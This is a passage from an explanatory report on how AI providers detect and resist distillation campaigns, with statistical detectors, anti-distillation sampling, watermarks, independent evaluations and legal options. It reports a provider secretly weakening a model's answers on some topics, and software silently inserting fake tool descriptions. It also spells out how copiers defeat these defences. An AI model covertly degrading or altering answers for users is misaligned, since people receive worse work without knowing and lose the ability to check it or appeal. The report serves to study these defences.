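Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. Comparing two sets of ordinary queries gives 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0, apart from random variation. If a campaign's queries have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another but only 0.25 to ordinary queries, comparing the campaign's queries with ordinary ones gives 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30, even if no single query looks strange.

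The detector sets its threshold for suspicious results by comparing 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches and taking the 95th percentile of the results. It needs no examples of hostile traffic. With a single comparison per window, it flagged 5.3% of ordinary windows, close to the 5% expected from this threshold. The standard version compares each window with 20 ordinary batches and averages the results, which removes much of the random variation and lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.3%.

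Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairs of hostile and ordinary query sets. The hostile queries came from four published extraction methods, which used medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts or text based on Wikipedia. The ordinary queries included film reviews, news items and medical questions that people had asked ChatGPT. For each pair, they held back a fifth of the ordinary queries for testing and drew 50 windows for each level of hostile traffic, then repeated the whole test with two more random draws.

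If only a fraction ρ of the requests in a window are hostile, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a wholly hostile window. When 5% are hostile, it is 1/400 of that value.

| Hostile share of window | Expected signal | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/400 | 59.0% |
| 10% | 1/100 | 93.7% |
| 25% | 1/16 | 100% |
| 50% | 1/4 | 100% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

*Detection rates from Liu, Guo and Dong; the signal is relative to a wholly hostile window.*

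Larger windows make a diluted campaign easier to detect. On five of the 14 pairs, when 10% of the traffic was hostile, the detector caught 4.8% of windows of 100 queries and 93.6% of windows of 1,500. When at least half the traffic was hostile, 100 queries were nearly always enough. Some of the training sets described earlier have only about 1,000 examples, so a provider would have to detect a campaign quickly to stop an operator from collecting one.

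To detect a campaign this way, a large provider has to divide its traffic into accounts or groups first, because the signal would be too weak in the traffic as a whole. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. If all of it came from exchanges at 7.2 cents, the price estimated earlier for an exchange of 10,000 tokens, the company handled about 2.6 billion exchanges a day. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million would then be about 0.1% of the total, and the signal would be about a millionth of its full strength. Under the test conditions, one of Moonshot's forwarding accounts would take 18 days to send the 100 queries needed, whereas all the accounts together would take about five minutes.

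However, the test probably overstates how well the detector would work in use. Its ordinary windows are random samples from the same source as the reference batches, while a real customer has particular interests. A law firm that sends 1,500 questions about contracts differs from average traffic just as a copier that sends 1,500 medical questions does. If applied to individual accounts, the detector could flag far more than 0.3% of honest customers. The 0.3% figure is also based on limited data. Fifty windows of 1,500 queries require 75,000 queries, more than a fifth of most of these data sets, so many windows must share queries.

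The hostile queries were also easier to recognise than those in some real campaigns. Text based on Wikipedia is easy to tell from film reviews, but Moonshot and DeepSeek are accused of forwarding questions that people had asked. Such queries are hard to tell from ordinary ones by their content, so a provider would have to rely more on what it knows about the accounts.

The detector also needs a reference set of past traffic that contains few hostile queries. When the researchers made 1% of the reference queries hostile, detection of windows with 5% hostile traffic fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they raised the hostile share of the reference to 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of the clean windows, because it had learned to treat a mixture as normal. Past campaigns were probably too small a share of a large provider's traffic to have this effect, but they could affect a small company with a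 specialised model. Ordinary use also changes over time, so the provider has to keep updating the reference, and each update could include a campaign it hasn't noticed.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because hostile accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of them hostile, and its detector catches 95% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The detector flags 950 hostile accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

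In general, if p is the share of accounts that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

pd/(pd + (1 − p)f).

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Hostile accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 1,000 | 2,997 | 25% |
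| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

*For a million accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile.*

Catching the last 5% of hostile accounts hardly changes the share of flags that are correct, while cutting false alarms to a tenth raises that share to about half. This is why Liu, Guo and Dong accept a lower detection rate at 5% hostile traffic than a rival method they tested. The rival caught 70.5% of traffic windows at that level but flagged 14.2% of ordinary ones.

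The third row uses their detector's best figures and assumes one window per account, but busy customers would fill many more. A company that sends 15,000 requests a day fills ten windows a day, or 300 a month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per window, it would trigger about one false alarm a month, so the provider would regularly investigate some of its largest customers.

Reviewing every flag by hand is slow. At 15 minutes each, the 10,940 flags in the first row would take one person about 16 months. Grouping accounts helps here too. If the 950 hostile accounts share payment cards or send requests at the same moments, investigators can review the linked accounts first. Most of the 9,990 honest accounts should have no such links, though a large employer's accounts would.

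Such decisions can affect many people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. These bans cover every kind of violation, not just copying. Successful appeals were about 3.3% of all appeals and 0.12% of all bans, but neither figure measures f, the share of honest accounts that the detector flags. The number of mistakes could be well above 1,700, because some honest users don't appeal and Anthropic may wrongly reject the appeals of others.

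The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately sets its safety classifiers, which look for dangerous content, to block some requests that are probably harmless. A user whose request is blocked loses one answer and can usually rephrase the question. A mistaken ban can shut down a small company's product, so banning a customer requires stronger evidence. In uncertain cases, Anthropic can ask the customer to verify their identity instead.

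### Customers who resemble copiers

Some legitimate customers are more likely than others to trigger false alarms. People who evaluate models send thousands of questions in a fixed format, often from a new account on the day a model comes out. They may ask the model to show its working, and they save every answer. A researcher who studies distillation does what a copier does, on a smaller scale. A firm that sorts 100,000 customer complaints overnight sends the same instructions 100,000 times. Paganini warns that companies with many developers could trigger the advisory's signals through heavy legitimate use, especially if employees share accounts.

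AI researchers have already objected to a related safeguard. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly weakened some of the model's answers to requests about building advanced AI systems, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics included open-model researchers, safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and former employees (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert called the hidden loss of access "appalling".

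Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This safeguard judged the subject of a request instead of looking for a campaign across many accounts, but it still shows that a small share of traffic can include much of one profession's work. Hiding the limits made the errors worse, because customers who don't know a classifier has flagged them can't appeal or move their work to another provider.

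### What monitoring requires providers to keep

To compare a thousand requests, a provider has to keep some record of them. This conflicts with zero data retention, where the provider promises not to store an organisation's prompts and answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms may need this promise before they can send confidential material to a model. A classifier can still check each of their requests as it arrives, and billing still requires a record of how much they use, but investigators can't compare the text of last week's prompts.

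Anthropic restricted the arrangement on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that it keeps prompts and answers from Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability for 30 days, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse, such as attempts to get round safeguards, espionage and data extortion, becomes visible only across many requests. The same records would also help to find copying.

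By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes everything except flagged material and whatever the law requires it to keep. Customers have to trust both Anthropic's staff and the accuracy of its detectors, because a false alarm can expose their conversations to a reviewer and keep them stored beyond 30 days.

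Many companies did not accept this policy because they found it made the best models difficult to use with sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). In response, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with the option to store the monitoring data in a cloud the customer controls.

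Anthropic has retreated less from data retention than the headline suggests. Its *Covered Models* still sets a default retention period of 30 days for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications, though Anthropic can withdraw this exception. These customers are probably among the least likely to run a copying campaign. But comparing prompts across organisations may become harder if many of them keep their own monitoring data.

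Detectors vary in how much they need to store. *PRADA* compares new images with old ones, so in its tests it kept 3,374 of the 6,000 images that an honest client sent to the digit model. MMD can store less if it uses a standard approximation of the kernel. Software could then convert each query to a fixed-length list of numbers, add the list to a running total for the account and delete the text.

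Liu, Guo and Dong advise providers to collect as little data as possible, to have a person review enforcement decisions, and to let customers appeal. These recommendations can conflict. If a provider has kept only running totals, neither its reviewer nor the customer can check the prompts to see whether a flag was a mistake.

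## Altering answers so that they teach less or can be traced

A provider that can't tell copiers from customers can still change its answers. It can leave out the parts most useful for training another model, or alter the text so that training on it works badly. It can also mark the text so that it can later recognise a model trained on it. Because the provider makes these changes for everyone, honest customers receive the altered answers too.

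### Withholding the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning trace is the most common of these defences. OpenAI and Anthropic return only a summary of it, and in several of the experiments described earlier, student models learned much less when trained without the reasoning.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* reports that Anthropic also stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's answers, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though it may have had reasons other than preventing copying. The paper also describes two measures revealed when Claude Code's source code leaked in 2026. One summarises the reasoning that Claude writes between tool calls. The other silently adds descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions, so that a copier who trained a student model on records of those sessions would teach it about tools that don't exist.

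Withholding a model's full working makes its answers harder to check. An engineer reviewing a load calculation needs to see where each figure came from, and a summary may leave out the step that went wrong. The engineer can ask for the full working in the answer itself, but so can a copier. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof, where removing steps would harm both a researcher and a copier. It also mentions that summaries can stop a model from revealing passwords and API keys that it has memorised.

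Jiang tried to measure the harm to customers. Removing the steps from the teacher's answers lowered the teacher's own score on a mathematics test from 78.4% to 12.6%. But deleting the steps from a finished answer shouldn't change its result, so the procedure probably removed or garbled many results along with the steps. If the training answers were damaged in the same way, that may explain part of the student's fall to 31.4%. A provider that hides reasoning more carefully can keep the final answers as accurate as before, and its customers mainly lose the ability to check them.

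Javaheri and colleagues tested how well summarising a teacher model's reasoning protects it against a copier who continues training with reinforcement learning. They had a weak model write substitute reasoning from the teacher's summaries and answers, then trained a student model on it. This student initially did worse than one trained on the teacher's full reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the two scored about the same on the harder mathematics tests. They found similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

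This probably works because the substitute reasoning only has to help the student solve more of the problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes more reliable. The students had at most 3 billion weights and trained only on mathematics, so the result may not hold for large programming agents. But the companies accused of copying already use reinforcement learning, so a summary may protect less against them than it does in tests that leave out reinforcement learning.

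### Choosing tokens that teach badly

An anti-distillation method changes answers so that they make poor training data but remain useful to readers. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the teacher is writing. The teacher picks each new token at random according to

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1/Z) exp(log p(· | x₁, …, xₜ; θ_T)/τ + λΔ(· | x₁, …, xₜ)).

The dot stands for each token in the vocabulary in turn, and p is the probability that the teacher, with weights θ_T, produces it next, given the text so far. The temperature τ controls how often the teacher picks less likely tokens. Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new term, Δ, estimates how much worse a student would get at a chosen task after training on that token. The provider sets the strength of Δ with λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling.

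The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy, with weights θ_P. It could train the proxy on each possible next token and see how its errors on the task change, but that would take about 100,000 trials for every token of the answer. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate once the direction g in which a small change to the proxy's weights raises its error fastest. They then save a second copy of the proxy, moved a small distance ε in that direction, which is slightly worse at the task. For each token,

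Δ = [log p(· | x₁, …, xₜ; θ_P + εg) − log p(· | x₁, …, xₜ; θ_P)]/ε.

Δ is positive for tokens to which the worsened copy assigns a higher probability than the original proxy does. The teacher therefore becomes more likely to produce tokens that a worse student would produce. The shortcut works because, for very small steps, training on a token changes the error at the same rate as moving towards greater error changes the token's log-probability. Generating each token of the answer then takes only two extra passes through the proxy.

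In the earlier example, the teacher gave "so" a probability of 60%, "therefore" 30% and everything else 10%. If τ is 1 and λΔ is 1 for "therefore" and 0 for the rest, "therefore" rises to 54% and "so" falls to 40%. A reader would hardly notice the change. At higher values of λ, the teacher starts to pick words that make no sense.

Savani and colleagues used a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion from a different family than the proxy. At a setting where the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, training left the student worse than before. Raising the temperature could also ruin the training data, but only when the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. A drop to 70% is still a large loss for the teacher, though. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* estimates that the method lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%.

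The published sample answers show problems that accuracy scores can miss. At a setting where the teacher solved 82.0% of the problems, the working is readable, apart from a stray remark that calls the woman in the problem "Stingy Betty". At 70.8%, the reasoning opens with unrelated words and tells the user that the model isn't designed for sales calculations, but then solves the problem correctly. An accuracy test would count that answer as a success, though a paying customer might not. At 28.4%, most of the text is gibberish. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests should also judge whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

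### Retraining the teacher or rewriting its answers

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the teacher. They retrain only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Written as a quantity to minimise, the training objective is

L = L_task − λ(1/N) Σᵢ KL(P ‖ Pᵢ),

where L_task keeps the teacher's answers correct, P is the teacher's distribution over the next token, and Pᵢ is the distribution of the i-th of N proxy students. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Training therefore pushes the teacher away from what a typical student would write. The second term applies only to the reasoning, so the final answer stays intact.

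The last layer is small, so a provider can train it with little computation and add or remove it without changing the rest of the model. Li and colleagues report that the teacher, Qwen3-8B, kept or improved its scores, while those of the student, a Llama model with 1 billion weights, dropped sharply. But they describe the altered reasoning as hard to follow, which also makes it harder for people to check.

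Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, leave the teacher model unchanged and have a second model rewrite its reasoning before the customer sees it. An automated search finds the rewriting instructions. One model proposes instructions, the software scores each one by how much it lowers the accuracy of several proxy student models, and the proposing model uses the scores to write better instructions.

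Student models trained on the rewritten reasoning scored below 20% on tests of school and competition mathematics. The largest reduction in accuracy was 61.3%, and stronger students lost more than weaker ones. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on the school problems and 22% on the competition problems, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

That improvement probably wouldn't carry over to a leading provider. The teacher had 7 billion weights and the rewriter about 120 billion, so a much stronger model was correcting a weaker one. A company that sells its best model has no better one to do the rewriting, and a weaker rewriter might introduce errors. Much of each answer also has to be generated twice, and the customer has to wait for the second version. Ma and colleagues required the rewritten text to keep its meaning, but they measured the teacher's quality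 mainly by the final answer, which doesn't show whether a reader could still learn from the steps.

### Sharing random numbers between accounts

Diao and colleagues propose a method that doesn't lower the quality of any single answer. It relies on the random numbers a model uses to choose its words. If these numbers are the same, the same prompt produces the same answer. Normally, the provider draws new ones for every request.

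Under lossless anti-distillation sampling, the provider sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts how many prompts each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the random numbers used to sample the answer. A single account never gets the same random numbers twice, so its answers are as good and as varied as before. But the third question about compound interest from one account uses the same random numbers as the third such question from any other account, so a copier who sends the same question from 100 new accounts gets the same answer 100 times.

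Diao and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data. With K accounts sending T prompts each, this limit normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under their method, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NT), where N is the number of groups that the copier's prompts fall into, and some further error remains because prompts in a group are not identical. Suppose a copier uses 1,000 accounts to send 500 prompts each, all from 50 groups. The 500,000 answers are then worth no more than about 25,000 independent ones, and the limit is about 4.5 times as large. If the prompts fall into more groups than the copier has accounts, this calculation predicts little or no protection.

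In the experiments, the copier asked each question in ten different wordings, and 70% of the matching prompts shared random numbers.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | Shared random numbers | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
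| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

*Scores from Diao and colleagues; the last column is calculated from them.*

The students still kept more than half of what they would have gained. The method would probably protect less against campaigns that forward real users' requests, because a copier who asks each question only once has fewer duplicates to lose. Diao and colleagues also acknowledge that a copier who worked out the grouping could arrange requests to avoid it.

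The method also affects honest users. Two classmates who paste in the same essay question could receive the same essay word for word if it is the first question each has asked on that subject. Researchers who evaluate a model through many accounts would see less variety than the model produces. Diao and colleagues suggest giving these researchers separate access.

### Marking answers with a watermark

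Another approach keeps the answers as useful for training but adds a provenance signal, a hidden statistical pattern that should later show up in any model trained on them. The usual method biases the choice of words. Before each token is generated, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select part of the vocabulary, then adds a fixed amount to the scores of the selected tokens. In one setting, Liu and colleagues favoured a quarter of the vocabulary and added 2 to each selected token's score. If the favoured tokens would normally have had a combined probability of 25%, this raises it to 71%. Where only one word fits, the bias changes almost nothing, so the text usually stays readable.

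A student model can inherit a watermark's bias because supervised fine-tuning trains it to choose the teacher's tokens, and more of those tokens come from the part of the vocabulary that the watermark favours. Tom Sander and colleagues called such watermarks "radioactive" in 2024. According to Diao and colleagues' summary of the finding, traces of the watermark remained detectable in the student even when only a small fraction of its training data carried it.

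To test a suspect model, the provider collects text from it and counts the favoured tokens. If the model has not inherited the watermark, a text of n tokens should contain about γn of them, where γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary. The score is

z = (G − γn)/√(nγ(1 − γ)),

where G is the number found. With γ at a quarter, 10,000 tokens should contain about 2,500 favoured ones. Finding 2,600 gives a z of 2.3. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about once in 100 tests, which is a p-value of 0.01. If the share stays at 26% over 100,000 tokens, z rises to 7.3 and the p-value falls to about one in 10 trillion. A provider can therefore detect even a weak inherited bias if it can collect enough text.

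### What a match would prove

A p-value of 0.01 means that about one innocent model in 100 would score at least as high as the suspect, not that the suspect has a 1% chance of being innocent. A provider that tests 500 innocent models should therefore expect about five such matches. A much smaller p-value can overcome this problem, but only if innocent models behave as the formula assumes.

Liu and colleagues found a case where they evidently did not. The researchers used three of the copying methods described earlier to train pairs of students, one on marked answers and the other on unmarked answers for comparison.

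| Copying method | p-value, unmarked answers | p-value, marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (plain imitation) | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

*Results for the radioactivity watermark.*

The QEDKS student that had trained only on unmarked answers got a p-value of less than one in 30 million. Taken alone, this would look like overwhelming proof that it had trained on marked answers. The formula treats each token as separate evidence, so a model that often repeats the same phrases can get an extreme score by chance. Liu and colleagues do not establish whether that was the cause here. With SODA, the unmarked student looked more suspicious than the marked one. A provider would therefore need to compare a suspected model with similar models that it knows were not trained on marked answers, and not rely on the formula alone.

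Even a reliable match proves only that the model trained on text from the teacher. It doesn't show who collected the text or whether they broke a contract. The text may have come from public web pages, as DeepSeek says of the OpenAI answers in its training data, or from a reseller's saved conversations. Someone else could also imitate a watermark to cast suspicion on the teacher's owner or a competitor, a risk that Liu and colleagues mention.

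Instead of relying on word counts, Ma and colleagues have the rewriting model add an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target to 10% of the answers. The provider later gives a suspect model the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target. With 20 test questions, this method recognised all three students in at least 99 of 100 trials. In at most two of 100 trials, it wrongly flagged a model that hadn't trained on the teacher's answers. An older method based on synonyms also recognised nearly every student, but even with only five questions it wrongly flagged such models in 76% to 80% of trials.

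A planted association is easier to explain to a court than a statistical bias, because a model that wasn't trained on the service's answers is unlikely to have learned it. However, the 100 trials for each model ran different prompts on the same model, so they give little evidence of how often unrelated models would match. The customer also receives the planted text, which is unrelated to the question.

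A provider can also check whether a suspect model resembles its own without marking any answers. DuFFin, a method that Liu and colleagues tested, compares how often the suspect and the teacher choose the same options on a set of multiple-choice questions. The three models that had copied the teacher agreed with it on 25%, 25% and 47% of 508 questions. Among the four that had not, one agreed on 71% and another on 55%. Both were Alibaba models, like the teacher, and probably shared some of its training. The plain-imitation and SODA students agreed with the teacher less often than their starting model did. The test can therefore flag a related model that did not copy the teacher, and may miss one that did.

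A student model that gives the teacher's name as its own is even weaker evidence of copying. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's answers could cause this, but so could training on ordinary web pages, where people had posted many conversations with ChatGPT. A careful copier can also remove the teacher's name from the training file with a simple search, so a model that gives its own name correctly may still have been trained on the teacher's answers.

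### How the defences did in independent tests

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the student models, tests and copying method used to evaluate it. Several groups have since tested these defences under other conditions and mostly found them less effective.

Jiang tested nine simple settings, including rewording every answer, replacing a share of them with wrong ones, and cutting them short.

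| Defence | Student's mathematics score | Teacher's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Rewording, strongest setting | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| 5% of answers wrong | 66.6% | 75.4% |
| 30% of answers wrong | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| Steps removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

*Most of the teacher's scores are calculated from the proportional losses Jiang reports.*

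Removing the steps was the only change that clearly hurt the student. The test has 500 problems, so each of the student's scores has a standard error of about 2 points, and the other differences could be chance. Rewording did not help because a correct solution in different words still teaches the same method. Wrong answers had little more effect, which fits Guha and colleagues' finding that checking answers added little to the value of a training set. The student's programming score never fell by more than about 3%, but its chat rating dropped from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 when 30% of the answers were wrong. The student was already capable before training, so there may have been little improvement for the defences to prevent.

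*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* tested antidistillation sampling with the original models, data and training, changing only what the copier was allowed to do. Simple cleaning of the collected text brought the student back above its starting score at every setting where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. When the copier could also send twice as many requests as it had prompts, the student recovered nearly all its lost accuracy at the three mildest settings. Letting the copier choose the first word of each answer added about 5 more points, which is one reason the option Anthropic removed matters.

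The paper argues that the copier's request budget should reflect how many requests the defence forces an honest user to make. If the teacher solves only 70% of the problems and all are equally hard, an honest user needs about 1.4 attempts per problem on average to get a correct answer, so it would be odd to assume that a copier tries only once. With a budget set this way, the student recovered almost completely at the defence's stronger settings, because these spoiled the answers more and so justified more retries.

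Javaheri and colleagues tested the same defence against a copier who adds reinforcement learning. They tried it at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on answers from the two milder settings scored almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one that had used reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but no provider could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance. The group thinks even a 10% loss would be too much.

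Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing ten defences, including the three anti-distillation methods described above. The teacher model had 72 billion weights and the student models had 7 billion. Each copier had 1,000 queries.

| Copying method | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (plain imitation) | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
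| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

*Average accuracy of the student on six tests.*

The largest reduction was 3.5 points, and in two of the nine cases the student did better with the defence. Trace rewriting had pushed students below 20% in Ma and colleagues' experiments, but here it lowered their scores by less than a point. The setting explains at least part of this difference. Most of the prompts were everyday chat requests, and five of the six tests were multiple-choice, so damage to long chains of reasoning would hardly show. The plain-imitation student also resembled the teacher no more than unrelated texts resemble each other, so it had apparently learned little that a defence could take away. These results show that the defences don't protect in general, though they may still work for long mathematical solutions.

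The provenance signals mostly disappeared in training. The p-values for the radioactivity watermark are shown earlier. The detector for a second signal, antidistillation fingerprinting, found nothing with two of the copying methods and almost nothing with the third. A third signal, GINSEW, hides a regular wave in the teacher's probabilities, but the detector's readings were close to zero for both marked and unmarked students. A thousand answers may be too few, because the watermark favours different words after different phrases and a student sees few phrases often enough to learn which words are favoured. A campaign with millions of exchanges might leave a clearer trace, but nobody has published such a test on a disclosed campaign.

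Liu and colleagues also trained student models on watermarked answers that software had first rewritten. One kind of rewriting lowered the students' accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points and the other by 5.2 to 11.4 points. Both made the students much less like the teacher. The experiment can't show whether rewriting removes a watermark, because even the students trained on the original watermarked answers showed no clear sign of the watermark.

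The remaining defences look for signs of copying in the queries a service receives. Two of the three query detectors flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS queries, which come largely from templates. Of the 20 batches of natural-looking prompts used for plain imitation, one detector flagged none and the others flagged one each. Each batch had only 50 queries, far fewer than the 1,500 that Liu, Guo and Dong usually used. The detector PRADA also flagged one of four legitimate batches, but four is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

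### Secretly altering answers for suspected copiers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to alter answers subtly and only for suspected copiers, which spares most customers. A copier whose account stops working can switch to another at once, as Alibaba did, but one who receives slightly spoiled answers without noticing may keep collecting them for weeks and then spend more money training on them.

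The advice depends on the provider suspecting the right accounts. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged about ten honest accounts for every hostile one. If the provider altered the answers for every flagged account, the honest customers would pay full price for worse answers without being told, as some Fable 5 users did until Anthropic made its hidden limits visible.

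Jiang's results suggest that an honest customer could lose much more than the copier. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by 18 points and the student's by about 1. A copier also has better ways to notice wrong answers, since it can run programs against tests, discard the failures and compare answers from several accounts. An accountant or a small software company usually has one account and relies on the answer, so an error may go straight into a tax return or a product.

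Some alterations could in principle do less harm. A wrongly suspected customer would lose little if trace rewriting kept answers correct and clear while making them nearly useless for training. But only its developers' own experiments have found a strong effect, and a defence that spoils the reasoning also harms customers who need to check it. If a provider openly withholds the reasoning instead, customers at least know that it is missing.

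Secretly altering answers is easiest to justify when a provider has strong evidence that accounts belong to a campaign, such as shared payment details and coordinated timing. But the provider could then ban the accounts instead, so the only added benefit of altering answers is that the copier wastes time and money before noticing. When the evidence is weaker, that benefit is less certain and the alteration is more likely to harm an honest customer.

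## Contracts, identity checks and government action

Legal rules could make the company behind a campaign pay for what it took, and identity checks could make banned accounts harder to replace. But distillation itself is not illegal in the United States, as AsiaOne points out, so a provider has to base its case on how the copier got the answers or on what the copier agreed to when it opened an account.

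### What the terms of service forbid

AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. Google's terms for the Gemini API contain a similar ban. All three restrictions depend on whether the new model competes with the provider's. A shop that uses GPT's answers to train a small model to sort customers' emails doesn't compete with OpenAI, but a start-up that uses them to train a general chatbot does. It is less clear whether a university group competes if it gives its model away. The Stanford group that released Alpaca in 2023 prohibited commercial use, partly because of OpenAI's terms.

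A contract binds only those who agreed to it. To win a case against Moonshot, for example, Anthropic would have to show who accepted the terms for each account, that this person acted for Moonshot, and that Moonshot trained a competing model on the answers. If a reseller opened the accounts under invented names, the reseller may be the only party to the contract. A laboratory that bought saved conversations from a data vendor may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. The best evidence of training is in the laboratory's records, which an American court can't easily obtain from China.

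Even a provider that proved all this might recover little. A court normally awards enough to put the injured party where it would have been without the breach. If the operator paid list price, the provider probably made a profit on the requests, and no provider has shown that it later lost sales to a student model. A judgment may also be hard to collect in China, which has no treaty with the United States on enforcing each other's court judgments. A company with business in America, such as Alibaba, therefore has more to lose from a lawsuit than one without.

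In practice, the contract terms mainly give a provider grounds to close accounts without going to court. Mahmood told the House Select Committee on China that enforcement is difficult because copiers keep changing their methods and providers want to keep allowing some kinds of distillation (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026).

### Other legal claims

Copyright gives a provider little protection. US copyright law covers only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by software. An answer written entirely by a model therefore probably has no copyright owner. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they may have in the answers to their customers. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes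 that there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Mahmood describes the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing more than 2,000 pages of Google's AI secrets. Answers that a provider sells to anyone with an account are much less clearly secret than internal documents. A hidden reasoning trace is more likely to qualify as a trade secret, because the provider tries to withhold it.

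Federal trade-secret law allows people to work out how a product functions by studying it (reverse engineering), and a copier could argue that distillation qualifies. But the law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so using false accounts would weaken that argument. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes could be trade-secret theft, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Those quotes came from an existing database, whereas a model writes each answer on request. According to Just Security, it is an open question whether answers collected in bulk qualify as trade secrets.

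The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. It fits the use of stolen API keys well, but it doesn't make every breach of contract a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the act merely by using their existing access for a forbidden purpose. A copier with a valid account could rely on this ruling, but one who returns under a new name after a ban is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company violated the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook expressly told it to stop. Just Security suggests the act may fit the campaigns better than trade-secret law does, because the operators used fraudulent credentials.

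Fraud is the simplest charge when an operator pays with a stolen card. Paying in full under a false name may also be fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that winning a contract by lying can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the laboratory took part in the deception, and the laboratory could say it bought access from a reseller in good faith.

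| How the company got the answers | Breach of contract | Computer misuse | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account in its own name | Strong | Weak | Weak |
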